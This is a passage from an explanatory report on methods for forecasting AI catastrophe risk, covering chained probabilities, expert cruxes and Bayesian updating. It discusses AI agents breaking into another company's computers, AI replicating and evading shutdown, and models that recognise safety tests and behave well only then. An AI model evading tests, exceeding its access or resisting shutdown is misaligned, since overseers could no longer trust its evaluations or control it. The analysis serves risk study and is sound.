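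0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 13%

Subtracting ten points from each probability in the chain gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of strong incentives is 70%, 80% or 90%, but if all their errors are in the same direction, the answer can change eightfold. When Carlsmith used his own low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

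The lowest estimates affect the product most. Raising a step's probability from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth. The best places to start improving on Carlsmith's number are therefore the difficulty of alignment and whether people could contain the damage.

The steps are still useful for locating a disagreement that a single overall probability would hide. In 2023 Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the same six premises. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They were more convinced than he was that powerful AI was coming and would be hard to align, but they expected people to limit the damage. They gave a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power,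 compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, but their six numbers multiply to only 0.2%. A likely reason is that each number combines several people's answers. If one forecaster gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each, their overall probabilities are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 25%. Organisers who want a group's overall probability should multiply each person's numbers together before combining the results.

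### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Critics of decomposition often cite the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. They argue that dividing almost anything into enough steps can make it look unlikely.

One cause is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% will give a six-step argument at most 26%, and at most 7% if somebody splits each step in two. No single number of steps is correct. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a slightly different list of claims. Unlike Carlsmith, it includes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Adding a step at 80% lowers the product by a fifth unless the forecaster raises the others to compensate.

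Correlated steps can distort the result even more. Imagine that alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 45% chance, and multiplying the three gives 9%. But the steps tend to happen together, because they have a common cause. The true chance of all three is:

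0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

A forecaster can get this right by raising the estimate at each step. If one step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the next step has a 72% chance and the one after that 79%. Most people find this difficult because they have to imagine that something they doubt has already happened, then work out what else would be true.

Carlsmith tries to allow for this problem. He writes that his probability for a trillion-dollar disaster goes up a lot once he assumes the earlier steps have happened, but nobody can say whether he raised it enough. Correlation can also work in the other direction, because a frightening accident could lead governments to act and make the next step less likely.

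He replies to the critics, in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. Good evidence for this comes from 1982, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the next year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though their scenario required an extra event. A story about an AI that escapes, copies itself and takes over could mislead people in the same way.

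Carlsmith also reworked his argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had deliberately made the two versions agree. A better check would randomly assign forecasters to the long or short version and compare their estimates.

The estimate may depend more on which outcome the chain leads to than on how many steps it has. A commenter in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, when one could also ask what has to happen for the world to become safe. Perhaps researchers must find a method that works, every leading developer must use it, and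 governments must stop anyone who refuses. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is 51%, which leaves a 49% chance that the world is still in danger.

That 49% is not the probability of a catastrophe, because the world could remain in danger for decades without one. But the same cautious 80% makes disaster look unlikely in one chain and safety look uncertain in the other. The forecaster has to decide which outcome would happen if nobody did anything special. For most technologies that outcome has been safety, but whether this holds for machines that plan better than people and have different goals is disputed.

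### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound even for the kind of disaster he describes, because his chain omits some of the ways it could happen. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a less capable system might seek power. The chain also omits people using AI to seize power for themselves, which this report's definition of malevolent AI includes.

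To include several routes, a forecaster works out each one separately and then combines them. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, did this informally in 2024, when seven members estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. One of them gave a 40% chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive in that time. If it did, the chance of AI causing that many deaths was 70%, and if it didn't, 20%:

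0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 40%

The two routes can't both happen, since superintelligence either arrives or doesn't, so the total risk is the sum of their probabilities. Counting only the superintelligence route would give 28% and miss almost a third of the risk.

This forecaster's 40% includes wars fought with AI as well as misuse and takeovers, so it isn't a probability of malevolent AI alone. It was also the highest of the six answers on AI, and the lowest was 1%. Samotsvety combined the six into an estimate of about 10%. Their ordinary average was 17%, but the group used a geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few high answers.

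### Models borrowed from engineering

Nuclear engineers have used decomposition for half a century. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the chance of a severe reactor accident from the chances of many smaller failures. The study used diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works. Both can show many routes to an accident, so they avoid the single chain's weakness of showing only one.

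*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor could fail, but nobody can do that for a system that people use for almost anything. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and deals mostly with the use of AI in hacking and in attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers only part of the risk of loss of control.

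It compares two methods, both developed by people who helped write the paper. The scenario-based method starts with a specific attack and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely they are to get through each stage, and how much harm a successful attack does. Experts then judge how much AI changes each number, using results from tests such as Cybench. If criminals attempt 200 attacks a year on hospitals, 5% succeed, and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $320 million. In practice, the experts give ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer draws thousands of random values from them to produce a range for the total.

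The alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A table gives each effect's probability under every combination of its causes, so the network can represent correlated steps, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. But each added yes-or-no cause doubles the size of the table. An effect with three such causes needs 8 entries and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

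Most current models avoid the difficulty by assuming their numbers are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say "is rarely justified". A model with five uncertain numbers has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. The assumption is particularly doubtful for AI, because a system that is good at finding software flaws is probably also good at exploiting them. Treating those abilities as unrelated can make a successful attack look much less likely than it is, as in the example of hard and easy alignment.

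The data are poor too. Test results show that a system can do something, but not how often anyone will use it to do harm. Reports of cyberattacks seldom record whether the attacker used AI. This will become harder to correct once most criminals use AI, because there will be few attacks without it for comparison. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they struggle to give informed estimates without any data to start from.

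The workshop found no agreement on which kind of model suits which risk, and results are hard to compare when two groups model the same threat differently. For now, these models are more useful for finding the stage of an attack where a safeguard would help most than for estimating the probability of catastrophe. There is still no validated theory for making that estimate.

### Pricing imagined disasters

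Every method so far requires someone to think of the disaster first. Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 21% chance that something missing from their list would kill more than a million people in a single year, about twice their figure for AI. This worried one of them, because probabilities become unreliable when the list of possibilities is incomplete.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the list longer. Writers invent detailed disasters, and then underwriters, who decide what insurers should charge for a risk, estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The method is based on an exercise the US government runs for terrorism insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off on a particular street corner in Atlanta and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, lost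 business and workers' medical costs, though nothing like it has ever happened.

For AI, the procedure would work like this:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or part of a government, writes a detailed account of a possible AI disaster. It sets out who is involved, what they do and in what order.
2. The agency sends the account to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate the chance of the disaster over a given period and the losses if it happens.
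3. Meanwhile the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for disasters of kinds that have already occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined disasters into one figure for the expected loss.
5. It publishes the account and the new estimates.
6. It writes another account and repeats the process.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. The scenario also shows where someone could have intervened, for instance by monitoring what people ask the AI system. Underwriters could then price the same scenario with that safeguard in place.

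The expected yearly loss from disasters is:

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂

Here λ is the expected number of disasters a year and ξ is the average loss from each. Subscript 1 refers to kinds of disaster that have already happened and subscript 2 to imagined ones. If known kinds cost $3 billion a year on average, and an imagined disaster has a 1% chance each year of costing $200 billion, the expected total is $5 billion a year. An analyst who relies on history still has some probability π of noticing an imagined risk. On average this analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λ₂ξ₂, which is $1.5 billion a year if π is 25%.

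Carpenter and colleagues conclude from this model that speculation helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts have started thinking of the same dangers. They say the agency should continue until another round is no longer worthwhile. They also argue that the method can calm people, because underwriters who had no part in writing a terrifying story are free to decide that it has almost no chance of happening.

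These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and the paper doesn't test them on real underwriters. The $1.5 billion is an error only if the underwriters' estimate is right. If they wildly overrate an imaginary disaster, the analyst who ignored it may be closer to the truth, and there are no real losses to check their estimate against. The argument about calming people also assumes that underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, but some might become less sceptical.

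The terrorism exercise supports only half of the proposal, because in it insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Specifying the location and wind direction makes the damage easier to estimate, but the chance of a bomb at that exact place and time is practically zero. To get a useful probability, the underwriters would have to price all the attacks that the scenario represents, and the paper leaves open how much detail that takes. Writing scenarios is the part of the proposal most likely to work, since it can reveal an overlooked route to harm even if nobody believes the price.

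### Assumptions behind the steps

An argument can also depend on assumptions that are not among its steps and so never receive a probability. Bareis and colleagues looked for such assumptions in a review of 81 papers. They found bold claims with little support, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of tipping points. Many papers treat AI as a competitor that will overtake people, an idea the review traces to Alan Turing's imitation game. Others define dangerous AI as a machine that becomes conscious, and one expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few consider who owns the infrastructure or how politics might affect the outcome.

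These assumptions affect different steps of Carlsmith's chain, and his argument doesn't need all of them:

| Assumption in the literature | Step it affects | Whether Carlsmith relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress will accelerate | APS systems become possible | No, but he needs enough progress by 2070 |
| AI is a rival that will overtake humans | APS systems become possible | Partly, for tasks that bring power |
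| AI will become conscious and develop motives of its own | Systems seek power | No, planning towards a wrong goal is enough |
| Companies, infrastructure and politics can be left out | Incentives, deployment and loss of human power | No, but he compresses them into a few numbers |

It is fair to criticize papers that rely on machine consciousness, but that criticism doesn't weaken the argument from power-seeking. An AI could seek power without being conscious, just as a chess program can take an opponent's queen without being conscious.

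The criticism about politics is more serious for Carlsmith. He discusses competition, regulation and the difficulty of international agreement, but he uses a single number for the probability that damage from AI would grow into a permanent loss of human power. He put it at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. That probability depends on who could switch the systems off, whether they would want to, and how far hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on them by then.

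The review covers only peer-reviewed papers that two databases listed by September 2024, and Bareis and colleagues note that books, blogs and other unreviewed work dominate this debate. Weak arguments in those 81 papers don't show that the best arguments are weak. Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to the conditions that would have to exist for it to happen. A forecaster can follow that advice and still use a chain of causes, because they can check some of those conditions today, such as how much control companies give their AI systems.

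## What evidence should change the forecast

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could be a warning of something worse or a lesson about careless security. How far it should move a forecast depends on how likely such an event would be if AI were heading for disaster, compared with how likely it would be otherwise.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change:

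odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Take the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and suppose that an AI agent breaks into another company's computers this year. A forecaster might think that such a break-in had a 60% chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance in a world that isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3. Here is what it does to two people who agree on those numbers but started from different places:

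| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Both people tripled their odds in response to the break-in, but the gap between their probabilities grew from 19 percentage points to 40. So people who still disagree after seeing the same evidence aren't necessarily ignoring it.

The absence of a break-in would also be evidence. It has a 40% chance if catastrophe is coming and an 80% chance if not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the forecaster who started at 20% should drop to 11%. This forecaster gives the break-in a 28% chance overall, and the average of the two possible results (0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%) is 20%. The average always equals the starting probability, so anyone who expects the next few years of news to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

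The hard part is choosing the 60% and the 20%. Writing them down in advance helps, because almost any event can seem expected once it has happened. It's also easy to count the same evidence more than once. Three break-ins with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 27 if they were independent, enough to raise a forecast from 1% to 21%. But if all three happened because companies made the same mistake in setting up their tests, the later two add little to the first.

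### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to work out together what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after the XPT had failed to bring experts and superforecasters closer together.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

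Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the world's population stayed below 1 million or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion. For eight weeks they argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

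The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

The collaboration is fairly good evidence against a common explanation for the XPT's result, which was that superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments. When the organisers asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics thought that too many things would have to go wrong at once, that killing everybody is very difficult, and that thought experiments are poor evidence. The concerned group thought that nobody knew how to align powerful AI,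 that progress was fast, and that companies had reasons to be careless.

One sceptic changed their estimate after noticing the averaging rule above. They had started at one in 100 million, then guessed there was a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the estimate, almost certainly upwards. That meant the estimate was already too low, so they raised it tenfold, and later to one in a million.

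### The short-run cruxes

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them meant to resolve by 2030. They turned 33 into questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four into questions that took about an hour each. Each participant estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk if it didn't happen, since the two risks, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the participant's original estimate.

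A good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely. News that would terrify everyone is of little use as a test if it has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called the value of information:

value = P(C) × D(risk if C) + P(not C) × D(risk if not C)

C is the crux, and D measures how far a new probability q is from the old one, p:

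D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In one example from the study, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Learning that it can would raise the person's risk estimate to 28%, and learning that it can't would lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the expected value of learning the answer is about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so this question provides about 2% of that value, which is good by the study's standards.

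These are the median answers to some of the questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.10% |
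| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.20% | 17.8%, 0.12% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17%, 3% | 32%, 0.25% | 22%, 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 32.4%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 16.7%, 0.02% |
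| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 23.8%, 0.10% |

The question about METR was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, that is roughly 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

Most of this convergence would come from METR not finding the dangerous abilities, which would lower the forecast of the concerned member of that pair to 19.4%. If METR did find them, the concerned member's forecast would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's only to 0.22%, leaving the two further apart than before. The median sceptic would react more strongly than the sceptic in that pair to a positive finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but considered one very unlikely.

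No single question could be expected to change the sceptics' forecasts much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. The organisers also didn't ask what people would believe if several cruxes came true together, which might have changed their forecasts more.

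Each group would be most influenced by its own side. The question about alignment researchers was the most informative short-run question for the concerned group but had no value for the median sceptic, for whom the best question was the one about superforecasters. This isn't necessarily tribal, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something important. But the evidence is circular, since the superforecasters would be waiting for each other to change their minds.

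Several popular topics of public debate had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy grows by 4% a year and whether the US government requires tests of AI systems before release.

But people may not be good at predicting their own reactions. One question asked about two AI disasters in a row, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing at least $10 billion of damage. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, the median participant said that such disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, lower than if no such disasters happened, so the same news would be a reason for relief. Perhaps the extra time led people to consider how governments would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that with 11 people in each group, chance explains much of the ranking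 of questions, especially among the sceptics.

### Disagreements that would outlast 2030

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they expected very different things to follow. The concerned group's median estimate for the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

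The sceptics expected the delay partly because some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and because robots might improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or because people decided against it. The concerned group put this chance at 4%.

Another part of the disagreement was about the cause of extinction:

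| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about 17 for misuse and 600 for extinction that AI causes intentionally. Evidence that criminals are using AI more often would therefore do little to settle their disagreement, though it matters a great deal for other reasons. Evidence about what goals AI systems acquire would do more to settle it.

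The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods and for less extreme harms. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse within a thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. By 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the thousand-year figures are more useful as a description of attitudes than as forecasts. Many of the sceptics still saw a substantial risk of serious harm, mostly after 2100.

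Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would make catastrophe more or less likely. Ten thought that the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year before 2070 would make it more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Growth that fast would mean that AI was very powerful, but it might also mean that people had learned to control it.

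These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This is the reference class problem again, and no event before 2030 is likely to resolve it.

### Conditional trees

The 2023 cruxes came from eight weeks of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute also tried a more systematic way to find cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

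A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event raises or lowers the probability of a final outcome. To build one, an interviewer asks an expert for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asks for an event that would substantially change this estimate and is at least 10% likely to happen by an earlier date, such as 2030. Assuming that event has happened, the expert gives a new estimate and names another event for a later date, and so on. Someone might start at 3%, double that to 6% if an AI system resists shutdown by 2030, and triple it to 18% if one also kills many people by 2050.

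Most answers in an interview are too vague to score. Question writers turned them into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of extinction risk. The organisers then ranked the questions by their value of information.

The superforecasters did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The organisers compared these with 13 questions from the interviews, nine of which were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The most informative question from the interviews asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. It provided 6.34% of the information that a definite answer about extinction would. The most informative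 popular question, about success in aligning superintelligence, provided 0.28%.

One of the better forecasting questions for 2030 covered less dramatic harms. It would resolve as yes if, for instance, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or kept at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Few people following AI news would think to watch for these harms, and a count of deaths would not include them.

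The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because only their organisers were looking for questions that bear on extinction. A question about when AI will pass a test may be popular on the platforms just because people want to know the answer. Still, the result is a useful warning to anyone who follows AI through popular forecasting questions. Only 7% of the platforms' questions concerned concrete harms from AI, compared with 20% of the interviews'.

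The evidence for the method is also thin. Eight superforecasters, most of them sceptical about extinction, supplied the ratings, and participants gave some of their forecasts in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the process takes a lot of work and suggest using language models for parts of it. Until the questions begin to resolve in 2030, nobody can check whether forecasters will change their minds as they predicted.

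### Two readings of the 2026 break-in

The 2023 participants named their cruxes three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they could not have tailored the questions to that event. This makes their questions a fairer test than any that commentators propose now.

On one reading, which the UN's scientific panel takes seriously, the break-in was an early sign of loss of control. Much of the earlier evidence came from laboratory experiments, but this time the agents broke into another company's computers. If today's agents can do this, more capable ones could presumably do worse.

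The other reading, which is close to the panel's default explanation, is that the incident happened because the test was set up badly, and that it did limited damage. It fell far short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. Companies have always had accidents with new technology, and they usually respond by making it safer.

Both readings can be true, since better security could have prevented the break-in without changing whatever led the agents to attempt it. But they lead to different predictions. If poor set-up was the main cause, there should be fewer such incidents per hour of agent use, even as the agents improve. If misaligned goals were the main cause, incidents should continue in well-secured settings and become more serious as the agents become more capable. A forecaster can write down these predictions today and check them in a year.

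The break-in alone didn't meet the conditions of the METR question, because an evaluator would also have to conclude that AI could replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The question doesn't make clear how hard the AI must be to deactivate. An AI system that pays several cloud services to host copies of itself would be hard to switch off, but one that hides inside other companies' secured data centres would be much harder.

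The question about shutting down an AI system that seeks power matches the break-in most closely. It counts hacking that no person directed, but it also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million, and it isn't clear that stopping a group of agents would be enough. The question about 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is easier to judge, because the break-in fell far short of both thresholds.

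If the shutdown question resolved as yes, then by their own answers the median sceptic should go from 0.1% to 0.2% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 30%. These updates correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2 and 1.3. Someone who jumped from 0.1% to 10% because of the break-in would need a ratio of about 110, and would have to explain why such an incident was 110 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was not.

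An onlooker could reasonably change their forecast more than either group did. The concerned group had given this event a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%, so the event was six times as likely under the concerned group's view of AI. If it happened, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should give the concerned group's view about 86% of the weight. Their estimate of the risk would rise from about 13% to 26%, though neither group's own estimate changed nearly as much.

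This calculation also has to include the sceptics' successes. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem by 2030, while the concerned group gave 10%. If OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations holds up, it favours the sceptics by two to one. Combining both results leaves odds of three to one for the concerned group, or 75%. The exact figure means little because these are ten-minute forecasts from small groups, but counting both sides' successes is better than counting only those that suit one's own side.

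The mathematics result also shows that a surprising capability can be a poor crux. Neither group had expected such a breakthrough to make it much more worried. The median concerned participant's estimate of the risk was lower if the breakthrough happened than if it didn't.

### When a model recognises a test

Models' ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, makes passing a safety test weaker evidence that an AI system is safe. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weaker.

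Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal. A safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time, and a harmful one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. After a pass, the chance that the model is harmful falls from 10% to 2.3%.

Now suppose that a harmful model recognises the test four times out of five and then behaves just like a safe one. Its chance of passing is:

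0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful is still 8.6%. The test has become almost worthless, even though a safe model is no more likely to fail it than before.

More tests help only if they differ. If the model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each test, ten passes would bring the probability down to about 2%. But tests from the same developer often look alike. If there is an 80% chance that the model recognises all ten and a 20% chance that it recognises none, ten passes leave the probability at about 8.2%, barely lower than after one pass.

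The METR crux has the same problem. It was expected to reduce disagreement mostly because evaluators might find nothing, which would make the concerned group less worried. If a model can hide an ability when it recognises a test, finding nothing is weaker evidence, and the crux might close even less than 5% of the gap.

Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, because a system hiding a harmful goal would have no reason to reveal it. But bad behaviour can also be weaker evidence when a model believes it is in an exercise, since it might attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. If OpenAI's agents treated Hugging Face's computers as part of an exercise, the break-in tells us less about their goals, though it would still show that a model that mistakes reality for a test can hurt other people.

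Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these difficulties, because a model has less reason to treat a real customer's request as a test. But this evidence doesn't rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn.

### From small harms to large ones

Small incidents are much more common than disasters, so forecasters may want to count them and extrapolate. Statistical projections from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported cases, suggest that it could record six to eleven times as many incidents a year by 2030. The projected growth is fastest for misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety.

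A count of this kind measures reported incidents, which can increase for several reasons. If people use AI ten times as much and it stays equally safe, incidents will rise about tenfold. Journalists may also report cases they once ignored. One person has compiled about half of the database's reports, so that person's habits can affect the total too. The projections assume steady percentage growth and no new policy that slows it. When the forecasters tested their method on 2022 to 2024, it didn't beat a simple average in every year, though it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged.

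Even a perfect count would leave open how bad the worst incident might be. Researchers who study wars, earthquakes and other disasters often describe their sizes with a power law, under which the chance that an event exceeds size x, given that it has reached size x₀, is:

P(size > x) = (x / x₀)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as the death toll rises. If α is 1, events at least ten times as deadly are a tenth as common. If it is 0.5, they are about a third as common.

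Suppose an AI incident has killed at least 50 people, and we want the chance that it kills at least 820 million, roughly a tenth of humanity. That is 16.4 million times as many deaths. With an exponent of 0.5 the chance is about 1 in 4,000, and with an exponent of 1 it is about 1 in 16 million.

Nobody knows the exponent for AI, and a few small disasters wouldn't be enough to estimate it precisely. With ten incidents and a best estimate of 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval would be about 0.27 to 1.13. The chance of an incident reaching 820 million deaths would then be between 1 in 90 and 1 in 140 million. Multiplying the number of incidents by 11, as in the highest projection, makes very little difference compared with that uncertainty.

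The power law may also be wrong. It assumes that the same pattern holds from a crash that kills 50 people to a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions. Disasters might stop growing because people shut the systems down, or an AI system that had gained real power might cause far more harm than any trend in accidents would suggest.

LEAP's experts seem to expect something like the second possibility. A single power law would fit both their 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 and their 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity only if its exponent were about 0.2. The experts may have been inconsistent, since people find very small probabilities hard to judge. But if they expect the largest disasters to come from a different cause, such as AI systems seizing power, a record of ordinary accidents can't show whether they are right.

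## When a single probability says too little

A forecaster who gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe may have weighed a great deal of evidence or almost none, and the number doesn't show which. Some analysts therefore want forecasters to also state how much they don't know. Others think governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all, or should prepare for several possible futures without deciding how likely each one is.

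### Randomness and ignorance

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the problem with a die. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Imagine that you have seen only three of the die's six sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. If someone asks about the chance of rolling a star, you could reasonably give any of these answers:

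- 1/6, because you know of only one side with a star. Lohn calls this the Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour.
- 4/6, because two sides definitely have no star and the other four might. This is the Plausibility, or what remains after subtracting the evidence against.
- 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. This is the naive probability, which assumes that the unseen sides resemble the others.

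The roll is random, but the markings on the unseen sides are already fixed, and you don't know what they are. Risk analysts call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Turning the die over would remove the ignorance. If the other three sides were blank, all three answers would become 1/6. If those sides all had stars, the answers would all become 4/6.

The 1/3 also depends on an unsupported assumption about the die's unseen sides. Someone who thinks each unseen side is equally likely to be blank or starred would calculate 1/6 + ½ × 3/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

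Lohn argues that ignorance is the larger part of our uncertainty about AI. Hacking is common enough for analysts to collect statistics on it, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Even a precise measurement can leave us ignorant of most of what matters. In one study, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That figure describes how the models behaved in the simulation, but we still don't know how a real crisis would differ or whether leaders would take a machine's advice.

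### Three numbers instead of one

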